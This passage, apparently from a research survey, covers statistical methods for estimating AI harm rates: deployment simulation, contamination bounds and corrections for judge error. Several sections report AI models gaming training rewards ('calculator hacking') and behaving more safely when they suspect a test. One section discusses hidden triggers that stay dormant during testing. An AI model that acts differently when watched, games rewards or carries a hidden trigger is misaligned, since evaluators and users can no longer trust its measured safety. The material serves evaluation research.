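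A developer can combine the harm rates for the two kinds of traffic if it knows their shares. Suppose 0.5% of requests seek something harmful, and the model responds harmfully to 5% of these and 0.01% of all other requests. The overall harm rate is 0.035%, so a benchmark that correctly measures the 5% gives a figure more than 140 times the overall rate. If the share of harmful requests doubled, the overall rate would rise to 0.06% but the benchmark result would not change. The developer needs the benchmark to estimate the harm rate for harmful requests and a traffic sample to estimate the shares.

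Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct approach at OpenAI. They drew a uniform random sample of user turns from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next response. The rate of misbehaviour in these responses is their forecast of the new model's rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments.

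For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the types also covered by OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had caused misbehaviour in the past, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its error was lower for 11 of 20 types, but its average error was not lower.

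The largest forecasting error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, they found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently, rather than from out-of-date conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Forecasts can therefore be wrong even when the prompts are representative, if the simulated environment doesn't match deployment.

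The sample also excluded enterprise, API and coding-agent use, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Applying the forecasts to these groups requires a further assumption.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Meng's identity assumes that a case's outcome is the same whether or not the case is sampled. This is reasonable for voters, whose choice doesn't depend on whether a pollster calls. But if an AI system recognises a test and behaves differently, selecting a case changes its outcome. Even a test that included every deployment query exactly once would then be biased, although the formula gives an error of zero when $f = 1$, because the test has no chance of sampling how the system behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

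The best evidence that this matters comes from experiments. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research altered models' reasoning about whether they were being tested. Suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and introducing it reduced misbehaviour. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence of causation, not just correlation.

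It is harder to measure how often models recognise tests. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, searched the models' visible reasoning on hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of its other episodes.

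Suppose those two rates reflect a real effect, and the model suspects a test in half of all test episodes and never in deployment. The unsafe rate would then be 31.5% in testing and 39% in deployment. With 100 test episodes, the 95% interval is wide enough to include 39%. With 10,000, it runs from 30.6% to 32.4%. Adding episodes narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias, because the model still suspects a test in half of them.

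An evaluator might try to correct this by using only the episodes in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. That works if the episodes with and without suspicion contain equally risky tasks, but models may be more suspicious of some tasks than others. *SayDo* concludes that awareness doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically, and describes an episode in which the model suspected a test and acted unsafely anyway. The correction also needs a reliable sign of awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

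For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer used an AI judge to compare how often its model Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak evaluation, where the prompts try to get around the model's safeguards. A high rate is a useful sign that a test looks artificial, but the report warns that a low rate is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

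Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines whether the task or the environment makes a model suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them in the evaluation environment. Any additional suspicion on these ordinary tasks probably comes from the environment, which evaluators can improve. A task can be harder to disguise, since a request to sabotage a safety project looks like a test in almost any environment.

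Replaying real conversations removes many of these cues. Williams and colleagues report that suspicion of being tested was about as common in their simulated deployments as in production, and far less common than in traditional evaluations. But a random sample of ordinary traffic contains few of the rare, high-stakes situations for which developers build special tests, and models can probably recognise those tests most easily.

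Artificial tests can also overstate harm. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and the tests included fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, realism may not explain the whole drop. Still, an evaluator can't assume the true harm rate is always higher than the measured one.

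### A lower bound on the error

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an evaluator can be when a model's harmful behaviour depends on a hidden trigger. The trigger is present in at most a share $t$ of test inputs and at least a share $d$ of deployment inputs. On all other inputs, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. The evaluator sees only inputs and outputs and has no access to deployment data. Let $L$ be the difference in expected harm between inputs with and without the trigger. For any method of estimating deployment risk from $m$ independent test cases, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

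$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-t)^m.$$

With probability at least $(1-t)^m$, no test case contains the trigger. The two models then produce the same results, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate. But their true risks differ by at least $dL$, so the estimate is off by at least $dL/2$ for one of them. The published bound of $dL/4$ is therefore weaker than it needs to be.

Suppose the trigger always causes harm and nothing else does, so $L = 1$. Suppose also that the trigger is present in 10% of deployment inputs but only 1 in 10,000 test inputs.

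| Test cases | Chance that none contains the trigger | Published lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.1 points |

More testing appears to solve the problem in this table only because the evaluator is choosing between two models whose deployment risks are already known. An evaluator who didn't know those risks could run unlimited test cases and measure a harm rate of 0.01% precisely, but the test results alone couldn't reveal that the deployment rate was 10%, which is 1,000 times higher. If the trigger is the absence of any sign of testing, $t$ may be zero, and then even the published bound stays at 2.5 points however many cases the evaluator runs.

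The theorem's practical relevance depends on its assumptions. It shows that such a model could exist, but Srivastava says that typical trained models may not work this way. The theorem assumes that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from a safe one without the trigger, which is an especially strong assumption. The DeepSeek model in *SayDo*, for example, sometimes mentioned its suspicions and still behaved unsafely in many of those episodes, so testing revealed a lot about it.

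Some triggers are just conditions that the tests rarely cover. Srivastava describes a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and then sold to someone in a snowy region. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test more often in snow and weight the results by how often each customer drives in it. The bound applies to an evaluator who keeps drawing from the original test distribution, so it is a reason to change the test cases rather than to stop testing.

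A second theorem covers evaluators who choose each input after seeing earlier results, but it is much weaker. Its construction makes the trigger equally common in testing and deployment on average, so the guaranteed error is at most $tL/4$, or 0.0025 points in this example. To get a large gap against such an evaluator, Srivastava assumes that the deployment environment has a cryptographic key that the evaluator lacks. This assumption can hold for a planted backdoor, but it poorly describes a model that merely detects unrealistic prompts.

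Srivastava also proposes estimating risk by using a probe of the model's internals to detect the trigger. The proof for this method has an error. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 99% of inputs without the trigger and 80% of those with it, and the model is equally harmful on both. The estimate of harm on trigger inputs, which the paper calls unbiased, would be 24% too high on average. The error doesn't affect the bound for independent test cases.

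After releasing a model, Williams and colleagues apply the same graders to production traffic and compare the results with their forecasts. If an evaluator draws a probability sample from logs of finished conversations, evaluation awareness doesn't bias the estimated harm rate for that traffic, because the model responded before the conversations were selected. However, this estimate is available only after users have been exposed to the harm.

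## Contamination models: how far a bad fraction can move a harm rate

Before release, an evaluator usually can't measure how much a test differs from deployment, but can sometimes put an upper bound on the difference. Perhaps at most 5% of the test cases are faulty, or at most 5% of deployment requests are of a kind the test never covered. Simple algebra then gives the range that must contain the true harm rate, whatever happens in that 5%.

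The algebra comes from a model that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the observations follows the distribution of interest, and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$, called the contamination fraction, follows an arbitrary, unknown distribution. AI researchers also call a benchmark "contaminated" when its items have leaked into a model's training data, but that is a different problem.

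### Three ways for a fraction to be bad

Suppose the observed harm rate is $q = 2\%$, the test has enough trials that sampling error is negligible, and $\varepsilon = 5\%$. The range for the true rate $p$ depends on where the bad fraction is.

In Huber's own version, it is in the sample. For example, 5% of the test prompts may be garbled and resemble nothing that users send. If these prompts have an unknown harm rate $h$, then

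$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon h}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the garbled 5% of prompts never cause harm, all the observed harm comes from the other 95%, and the true rate $p$ is $2\%/0.95 = 2.1\%$. If 40% of the garbled prompts cause harm, they account for the entire observed rate of 2%, and $p$ is zero. So $p$ lies between 0% and 2.1%.

In the second version, the sample is sound but the target population contains a part that the sample missed. The mixture is then on the other side of the equation:

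$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon h.$$

With $h$ anywhere between 0 and 1, the true rate lies between 1.9% and 6.9%.

The third version limits only the total variation distance between the test and target distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Harm is an event, so $p$ differs from $q$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and lies between 0% and 7%. This version suits an evaluator who suspects both faulty cases and gaps.

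The table gives the ranges for three observed rates, all with $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

| Observed rate | Polluted sample | Target has an untested part | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% to 0.011% | 0.0095% to 5.01% | 0% to 5.01% |
| 2% | 0% to 2.1% | 1.9% to 6.9% | 0% to 7% |
| 20% | 15.8% to 21.1% | 19% to 24% | 15% to 25% |

A developer who claims that a model is safe needs the upper end of the range of possible harm rates. Pollution barely raises this limit, because bad test cases can lower the observed rate only by diluting the sample. An untested part of the population can raise the limit by almost $\varepsilon$, however low the observed rate is. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the observed rate is 0.01%, the upper limit is about 500 times the observed rate.

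The second version therefore matters most for safety claims. The missing part may also be riskier than average, since it includes the attacks nobody on the evaluation team thought of. Srivastava describes a language model tested on text in which toxic messages are rare and then used by people who mostly write toxic messages. If such messages make up 5% of real traffic and none of the test, the harm rate in real traffic could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%, and the test results can't narrow that range.

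The lower end of the range matters to someone who claims that a model is harmful. Under pollution, an observed harm rate of 2% doesn't show that the model ever causes harm unless fewer than 2% of the test cases are bad.

Horowitz and Manski (1995) developed bounds of this kind in econometrics in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They objected that researchers in robust statistics look for a single best estimate even though their error models leave the true value undetermined. They showed that one can often bound the true value under the same models.

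*Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, summarises the two kinds of error they treated. In "contaminated sampling", errors occur independently of the true outcomes, which gives the first range above. In "corrupted sampling", errors may depend on the outcomes, which gives the third. If 5% of a test's records are wrong, and every wrong record is a harmful answer marked as harmless, the true rate is 7%. Wrong labels can easily follow this pattern.

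The second range comes from Charles Manski's earlier work on missing data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains it with a survey of homeless people. Researchers interview a random sample and try six months later to find out who has a home, but can locate only some of the people they interviewed. The share with a home is lowest if nobody in the missing group has one and highest if everyone does. Molinari calls these limits worst-case bounds.

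### Adding sampling error

With a limited number of trials, the rate in the tested part is itself uncertain, so the evaluator replaces $q$ with its upper confidence bound $u$. The upper bound for the whole target population becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u + \varepsilon.$$

For 520 independent prompts with no observed harms, $u$ is 0.57%. If 1% of deployment requests are of untested kinds, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.57\% + 1\%$, or about 1.6%. The bound is valid if the prompts are a random sample of the other 99%.

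Adding more prompts reduces only the first term. The bound is 1.06% with 5,200 clean prompts and 1.01% with 52,000, and no number of prompts brings it below 1%. As Molinari notes, reducing the second term requires better data, with less of it missing.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) describes a similar limit for estimating the mean of a normal distribution under Huber's model. The best achievable squared error is of order $1/n + \varepsilon^2$, and the second term doesn't depend on $n$.

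For clean results, the rule of three makes the two terms about equal when $n$ is $3/\varepsilon$, which is 300 prompts if 1% of deployment is untested. Beyond this point, reducing the untested share usually helps more than adding prompts of the same kind. Doubling the test from 520 to 1,040 clean prompts lowers the bound from 1.57% to 1.28%, while halving the untested share instead lowers it to 1.07%.

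Clustering raises the combined bound by raising $u$. If the 520 prompts come in 52 families with a $\rho$ of 0.1, $u$ rises to 0.82% and the combined bound to 1.8%. If the evaluator knows nothing about $\rho$, $u$ is 5.6% and the combined bound is 6.5%.

### The smallest ε that overturns a claim

An evaluator often has no good estimate of $\varepsilon$. It is still possible to calculate how large $\varepsilon$ would have to be before a claim no longer followed from the results, and let readers judge whether that is plausible. For a claim that the harm rate is below $c$, when the target has an untested part, setting the upper bound equal to $c$ gives

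$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{c-u}{1-u}.$$

If the observed rate is 2%, again ignoring sampling error, an untested share of 3.1% is enough to overturn a claim that the true rate is below 5%. The figure is 3% under total variation and $1 - 2/5$, or 60%, under pollution, so a few polluted items do little to weaken a claim of this kind.

For 520 clean prompts and a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.43%. An evaluator could write, "With 95% confidence, the harm rate is below 1%, provided that no more than 1 in 230 deployment requests is of a kind we did not test." With the families of ten and a $\rho$ of 0.1, $\varepsilon^*$ falls to 0.18%, or about 1 in 550.

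Econometricians call this value a breakdown point. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition. They considered only the conclusion that the quantity of interest isn't at either end of its logical range (for a harm rate, exactly 0% or 100%). Jörg Stoye later extended the idea to any claim about the quantity.

The value of 0.43% is based on the assumption that every untested request ends in harm, which is rarely credible. If the evaluator instead assumes that the harm rate in the untested part is at most $h$, the formula becomes $\varepsilon^* = (c-u)/(h-u)$.

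| Highest harm rate assumed for untested requests | Untested share that overturns "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 0.86% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 30% |

Plotting these pairs gives a curve that separates the assumptions under which the claim holds from those under which it fails. People who disagree about the claim can use the curve to see whether they disagree about how much is untested or about how dangerous the untested part is.

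### Where ε can come from

Failed runs are the easiest source of contamination to account for, because the evaluator can count them. Suppose 20 of 500 agent runs crash or time out, and 12 of the other 480 end in harm. Dropping the failed runs gives a harm rate of 2.5%. Including them gives a rate between 2.4% (12/500), if all 20 are counted as harmless, and 6.4% (32/500), if all 20 are counted as harmful. This range does not include sampling error.

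Reporting only the 2.5% assumes that the failed runs would have gone like the others. Molinari notes that the observed data can't refute this kind of assumption. The assumption is doubtful here because a harmful action, such as deleting system files, can crash a run. Reading the logs of the 20 failed runs may be enough to classify most of them as harmful or harmless, and is much less work than doing another 500 runs.

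Known gaps in coverage give a second estimate of $\varepsilon$. Before release, the evaluator can draw a random sample of requests to an earlier model and count those that match nothing in the test. If 4 of 1,000 match nothing, the estimate is 0.4%, but $\varepsilon$ should be an upper bound. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance of error for this bound and 2.5% for the bound from the test. The untested share is then at most 1.02%, and after 520 clean prompts the harm rate in the tested part is at most 0.71%. The combined bound is 1.7%.

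This calculation covers only gaps that appear in past traffic, and a new model may attract new uses. The bound is also too loose to be useful when the gap is large. If the enterprise, API and coding-agent use that Williams and colleagues left out of their simulation made up 30% of traffic, the upper bound for all traffic would be above 30% whatever the simulation found. In that case, it is more informative to limit the claim to the traffic the simulation covers than to bound the rest.

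Audits of the test items are a third source. If a reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, we can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of the items are faulty. Faulty items usually count as pollution, so a share this small has little effect on the upper bound. The effect can be much larger if the fault reverses the recorded outcome, as a wrong answer key does.

In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) rank items by how well they agree with the rest of a test, so that reviewers can find bad items faster. They count an item as bad if its answer key is wrong, its grading is faulty, its wording is ambiguous, or it measures a different skill from the one intended.

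One method starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per item. For each pair of items, it finds the rising curve that best predicts the score on one from the score on the other. It then records the share of variance the curve explains, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the association. An item's fit is the average of these signed shares over all pairs that include it. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, its fit will be low, and reviewers should read it early.

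Hardy and colleagues tested the method on three AI benchmarks for which earlier studies had identified bad items: GSM8K, five subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU, and a set of high school maths questions. They added two tests taken by people, one with 31 items and 7,780 respondents and one with 20 items and 106 respondents. The table shows how often each method ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is chance.

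| Method | High school maths | GSM8K | MMLU | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 90.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 98.3% |
| Average correlation with each other item | 88.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| Correlation with the total of the other items | 78.9% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 89.6% |

The new coefficient detects bad items well, but on the AI benchmarks it is hardly better than an ordinary correlation between items. This is probably partly because most answers are either right or wrong, so a curve can fit them little better than a straight line. The gain is larger on the human tests, but it is based on very few bad items, and the larger of those tests had only one.

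The method also works with limited data. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 items and 50 respondents from each AI benchmark, and the coefficient ranked best on average among a large set of statistics. In 5,600 further samples of 8 to 512 items, it again came first among the methods that compare pairs of items.

A ranking doesn't estimate $\varepsilon$, however. If a reviewer reads the 100 most suspicious items and finds 30 bad ones, that 30% doesn't estimate the bad fraction of the whole set, and the unread items may contain more bad ones. The evaluator also needs to review a random sample of the remaining items, and can then combine the two groups by weighting each reviewed item by the inverse of its selection probability.

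None of the five datasets is a safety test, and the method may transfer poorly to safety tests. If every model refuses a prompt, the prompt's column has no variation, so the method cannot use its fit to judge its quality. Hardy and colleagues warn that the method may flag too many items when a test measures several distinct abilities, as a safety test covering many kinds of harm may. A prompt that exposes a weakness in one otherwise safe model would look faulty for the same reason. Deleting flagged prompts without reading them could remove the evidence the evaluator most needs.

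### How an overestimate of ε affects sample size

An evaluator who isn't sure of $\varepsilon$ may choose a slightly higher value as a precaution, but this can require many more prompts. The table gives the number of independent clean prompts needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 1% for different untested shares.

| Assumed untested share | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
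| 0% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 595 |
| 0.9% | 2,968 |
| 0.99% | about 29,700 |
| 1% | impossible |

Raising the assumed share from 0.9% to 0.99% multiplies the required sample by ten, because the harm rate allowed in the tested part is then close to zero.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that such jumps can occur even when the goal is still easily achievable. In their problem, a test has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, apart from a contaminated fraction. They count how many samples the best test needs to keep the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities below 10%. They study all three kinds of contamination and use the term "subtractive" for samples that miss part of the target.

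The example has three possible outcomes. In one version, a safe model gives the first two outcomes 50% of the time each and never gives the third. An unsafe model gives them 49.9%, 50.08% and 0.02% of the time. The third outcome is the best evidence, because a single occurrence proves the model is unsafe. With no contamination, about 11,500 samples from an unsafe model are enough to see it at least once with 90% probability.

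If the sample may have missed up to 0.018% of the target population, up to nine tenths of the third outcomes may be absent, and observing one takes about 115,000 samples. If the sample may have missed 0.02%, the third outcome may be absent altogether, so the test must rely on the tiny difference between the first two outcomes, which takes about 4.2 million samples. An evaluator who assumes 0.02% when the true share is 0.018% therefore uses about 37 times as many samples as necessary.

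Underestimating the share can be worse. If the evaluator assumes 0.018% but the true share is 0.02%, the test depends on an outcome that may never appear, and more samples make it more likely to declare the unsafe model safe. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that this failure is possible under all three kinds of contamination.

They built their example to produce these jumps and don't claim that the jumps are typical. They also show that a change in $\varepsilon$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ changes the required sample size by at most a constant factor, and that contamination much smaller than the difference between the two distributions has little effect. The problem mostly disappears for an evaluator who reports a bound on a harm rate instead of making a yes-or-no decision. After 520 clean prompts, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.9% to 0.99% raises the bound only from 1.47% to 1.56%.

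A single value of $\varepsilon$ is therefore a poor basis for planning a test with a pass mark. Calculating the sample size for several plausible values shows whether the plan is near a jump in the required size. If it is, using part of the budget to measure the untested share is likely to be more useful than running the additional trials.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

A common objection to these bounds is that they are too wide to guide decisions. A developer who learns that the harm rate is between 0% and 7% may feel they have learned nothing. The harm rate would also reach the upper end only if every untested request ended in harm, which hardly anyone believes.

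Defenders reply that a narrow interval also depends on an assumption, though an unstated one. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, argues that inference always needs assumptions about the population and the sampling process in addition to data. The ordinary interval around 2% assumes that $\varepsilon$ is zero, or that untested requests are exactly as risky as tested ones. Molinari recommends starting with the bounds that need the fewest assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range.

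For an observed rate of 2% and an untested share of 5%, such a report could look like this:

| Assumption about the untested 5% | Range for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| At most ten times as risky as the tested part | 1.9% to 2.9% |
| At least as risky as the tested part, and at most ten times | 2% to 2.9% |
| Exactly as risky as the tested part | 2% |

If the developer's limit is 5%, the claim of safety depends on the assumption that the second row adds to the first. Reviewers can then ask for evidence for that assumption, such as a small test of the untested kinds of request. If the limit is 10%, the wide bound is enough to support the claim, with no assumption about the untested part beyond its size.

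Wide bounds can also help an evaluator choose between two models. Suppose 2% of model A's scored runs and 5% of model B's end in harm, and 4% of each model's runs failed and have no score. A's harm rate is then between 1.9% and 5.9%, and B's is between 4.8% and 8.8%. B could be the safer model because the ranges overlap, but choosing A adds at most 1.1 percentage points of harm compared with choosing B, while choosing B could add up to 6.9. An evaluator who wants to limit the largest possible mistake should choose A. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses bounds of the same form to study the choice between two medical or social treatments when some of the trial's outcomes are unusable.

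The contamination model is harder to defend when nobody can justify a value of $\varepsilon$. A developer who wants a reassuring bound can assume 0.1%, a critic can assume 10%, and the test results can't show which is right. Reporting the smallest $\varepsilon$ that would overturn the conclusion avoids that choice, but readers still need some idea of how much of deployment the test missed. They can get an exact count of failed runs, but not of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

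## Judge errors when harm is rare

Contamination bounds allow for any pattern of wrong labels, so they are often too wide to be useful. Evaluators can usually narrow them by measuring how often a judge's labels differ from careful human ones and correcting the harm rate for those errors. This works well when harm is common, but at harm rates near 1%, the result depends mostly on how often the judge flags harmless responses.

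### From the true rate to the flagged rate

A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true harm rate $\theta$ is 1%, the judge's sensitivity $s$ is 90% and its false positive rate $f$ is 2%. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless responses. The judge therefore flags 2.9% of responses, almost three times the true rate, although it labels 97.9% of them correctly.

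Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives $(2.88\% - 2\%)/(90\% - 2\%) = 1\%$, the true rate. The correction requires a judge that flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

The next table shows how the same judge performs at other harm rates.

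| True harm rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

When harm is common, missed harms outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is too low. Below a true rate of about 17%, false alarms outnumber missed harms. At a true rate of 0.1%, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the flagged rate would barely change if the true rate fell tenfold.

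An error in the assumed false positive rate $f$ also distorts the corrected rate more than an error in the assumed sensitivity $s$. Suppose the false positive rate on the new data is 3%, but the evaluator still assumes 2%. The judge then flags 3.9% of responses, and the corrected rate is 2.1%, more than double the true rate of 1%. If instead the sensitivity is 80% and the evaluator assumes 90%, the corrected rate is 0.89%. A one-point error in $f$ shifts the corrected rate about ten times as far here as a ten-point error in $s$, because there are 99 harmless responses for every harmful one.

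Overestimating $f$ is more dangerous. If a model causes harm in 1% of responses, the true false positive rate is 2%, and the evaluator assumes 3%, the corrected rate is −0.14%. Software will usually report this as zero, so the model will appear harmless.

### A judge that flags nothing

If a judge flags no responses, the corrected rate can't be above zero, however much harm the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case from their own company's food-ordering agent, where an automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. They conclude that a gate that flags nothing cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

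The evaluator still needs to know the judge's sensitivity, $s$. The flagged rate $q$ is at least $s\theta$, so the true rate $\theta$ is at most $q/s$. Dividing an upper confidence bound on $q$ by a lower confidence bound on $s$ therefore gives an upper bound on the true rate. This calculation doesn't require knowing the false positive rate.

Suppose a judge flags none of 1,000 independent responses. The flagged rate is then at most 0.37% with 97.5% confidence. The evaluator also runs the judge on known harmful responses and calculates a 97.5% lower bound for its sensitivity. The two bounds together give a 95% upper bound on the harm rate.

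| Known harmful responses caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78% | 0.47% |
| 2 of 9 | 2.8% | 13% |
| 0 of 23 | 0% | no bound |

The last two rows use counts from Zhang and colleagues, whose gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and 0 of 23 defects in another. They counted problems and defects rather than responses, so the rows only illustrate the arithmetic.

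The cause in their case was mostly that the language model judge's notes were not connected to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Running the gate on a few conversations with known defects would have exposed the problem.

### Uncertainty about the judge

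Evaluators estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a group of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in these estimates in the confidence interval. They count correct answers, but the same formula applies to harmful ones. With $n$ responses in the test, and $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

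$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The terms inside the brackets account for sampling error in the flagged rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Dividing by $(s-f)^2$ widens the interval when the judge barely distinguishes harmful from harmless responses.

Suppose the judge in the example labels 10,000 test responses, and the calibration set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. At a harm rate of 1%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the judge's error rates as known would report 0.19 points. About 98% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 100 harmless responses, so judging a million more test responses would hardly reduce it.

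Labelling more harmless responses helps. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the calibration budget, which here suggests labelling about 15 harmless responses for each harmful one. With the same 200 labels, this split lowers the standard error to 1.2 points.

A small calibration set may also contain no false positives. With 100 harmless responses and a true false positive rate of 2%, this happens 13% of the time. The formula then uses a false positive rate of zero and gives an interval of about 2.8% to 3.6%, which excludes the true harm rate of 1%. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary flagged response and one imaginary unflagged response to each calibration group, with a similar adjustment for the test set. This gives a much wider interval, 0% to 4.3%, which contains the true rate.

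The simulations used a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. Coverage of the corrected intervals was close to 95% at all 21 true rates tested between 0 and 1. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled.

The same human labels might be more useful without the judge. If humans label 200 randomly chosen responses and the evaluator ignores the judge, the standard error at a 1% harm rate is 0.70 points, less than half of the 1.6 above. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge is more precise. For large samples at a 1% harm rate, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses needs to be right about 99% of the time. A judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false positive rate below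 about 0.7%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None met the condition for that data, even though preferences are much more evenly split than harmful and harmless responses.

### Three approaches to using human labels

Human labels can also support a pass-or-fail test of whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold $\alpha$. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the rate at which the judge would flag outputs from a model with failure rate $\alpha$, which is $f + (s-f)\alpha$. They then lower this rate to allow for sampling error in both the test and the calibration set. The model passes if the judge flags its outputs at less than this adjusted rate.

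With 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration responses, a model passes as "below 5%" if the judge in the example flags fewer than about 4.2% of its responses, which is achievable. The limit for "below 1%" is about 0.6%, but the judge flags 2% of responses even from a model that never causes harm. Such a model would pass only about 5% of the time, when the calibration set happened to overestimate the false positive rate. For it to pass half the time, the calibration set would need about 750 harmless responses. If humans labelled the model's responses instead of the judge, 299 independent responses, all labelled harmless, would be enough to support "below 1%".

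According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false certifications in finite samples. The theorem is weaker because it allows extra error that disappears only as the test set and both calibration groups grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the error rate stayed at the intended 5%, but the test usually had less power than prediction-powered inference.

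*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the judge's error rates together. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping $s$ and $f$ within chosen intervals. By default these are 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. The limits prevent a small calibration set from producing implausible error rates.

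On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, roughly the same improvement as 10% more human labels would give. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. Limits that exclude the true error rates cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, this bias comes mainly from a wrong false positive rate. Their proofs cover fixed values of $s$ and $f$ rather than the intervals they use in practice.

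Prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier, doesn't estimate $s$ or $f$ at all. It corrects the judge's overall rate with human labels on a random sample of the same responses:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar J_{\text{all}} + \bigl(\bar H - \lambda\,\bar J\bigr)_{\text{labelled}}.$$

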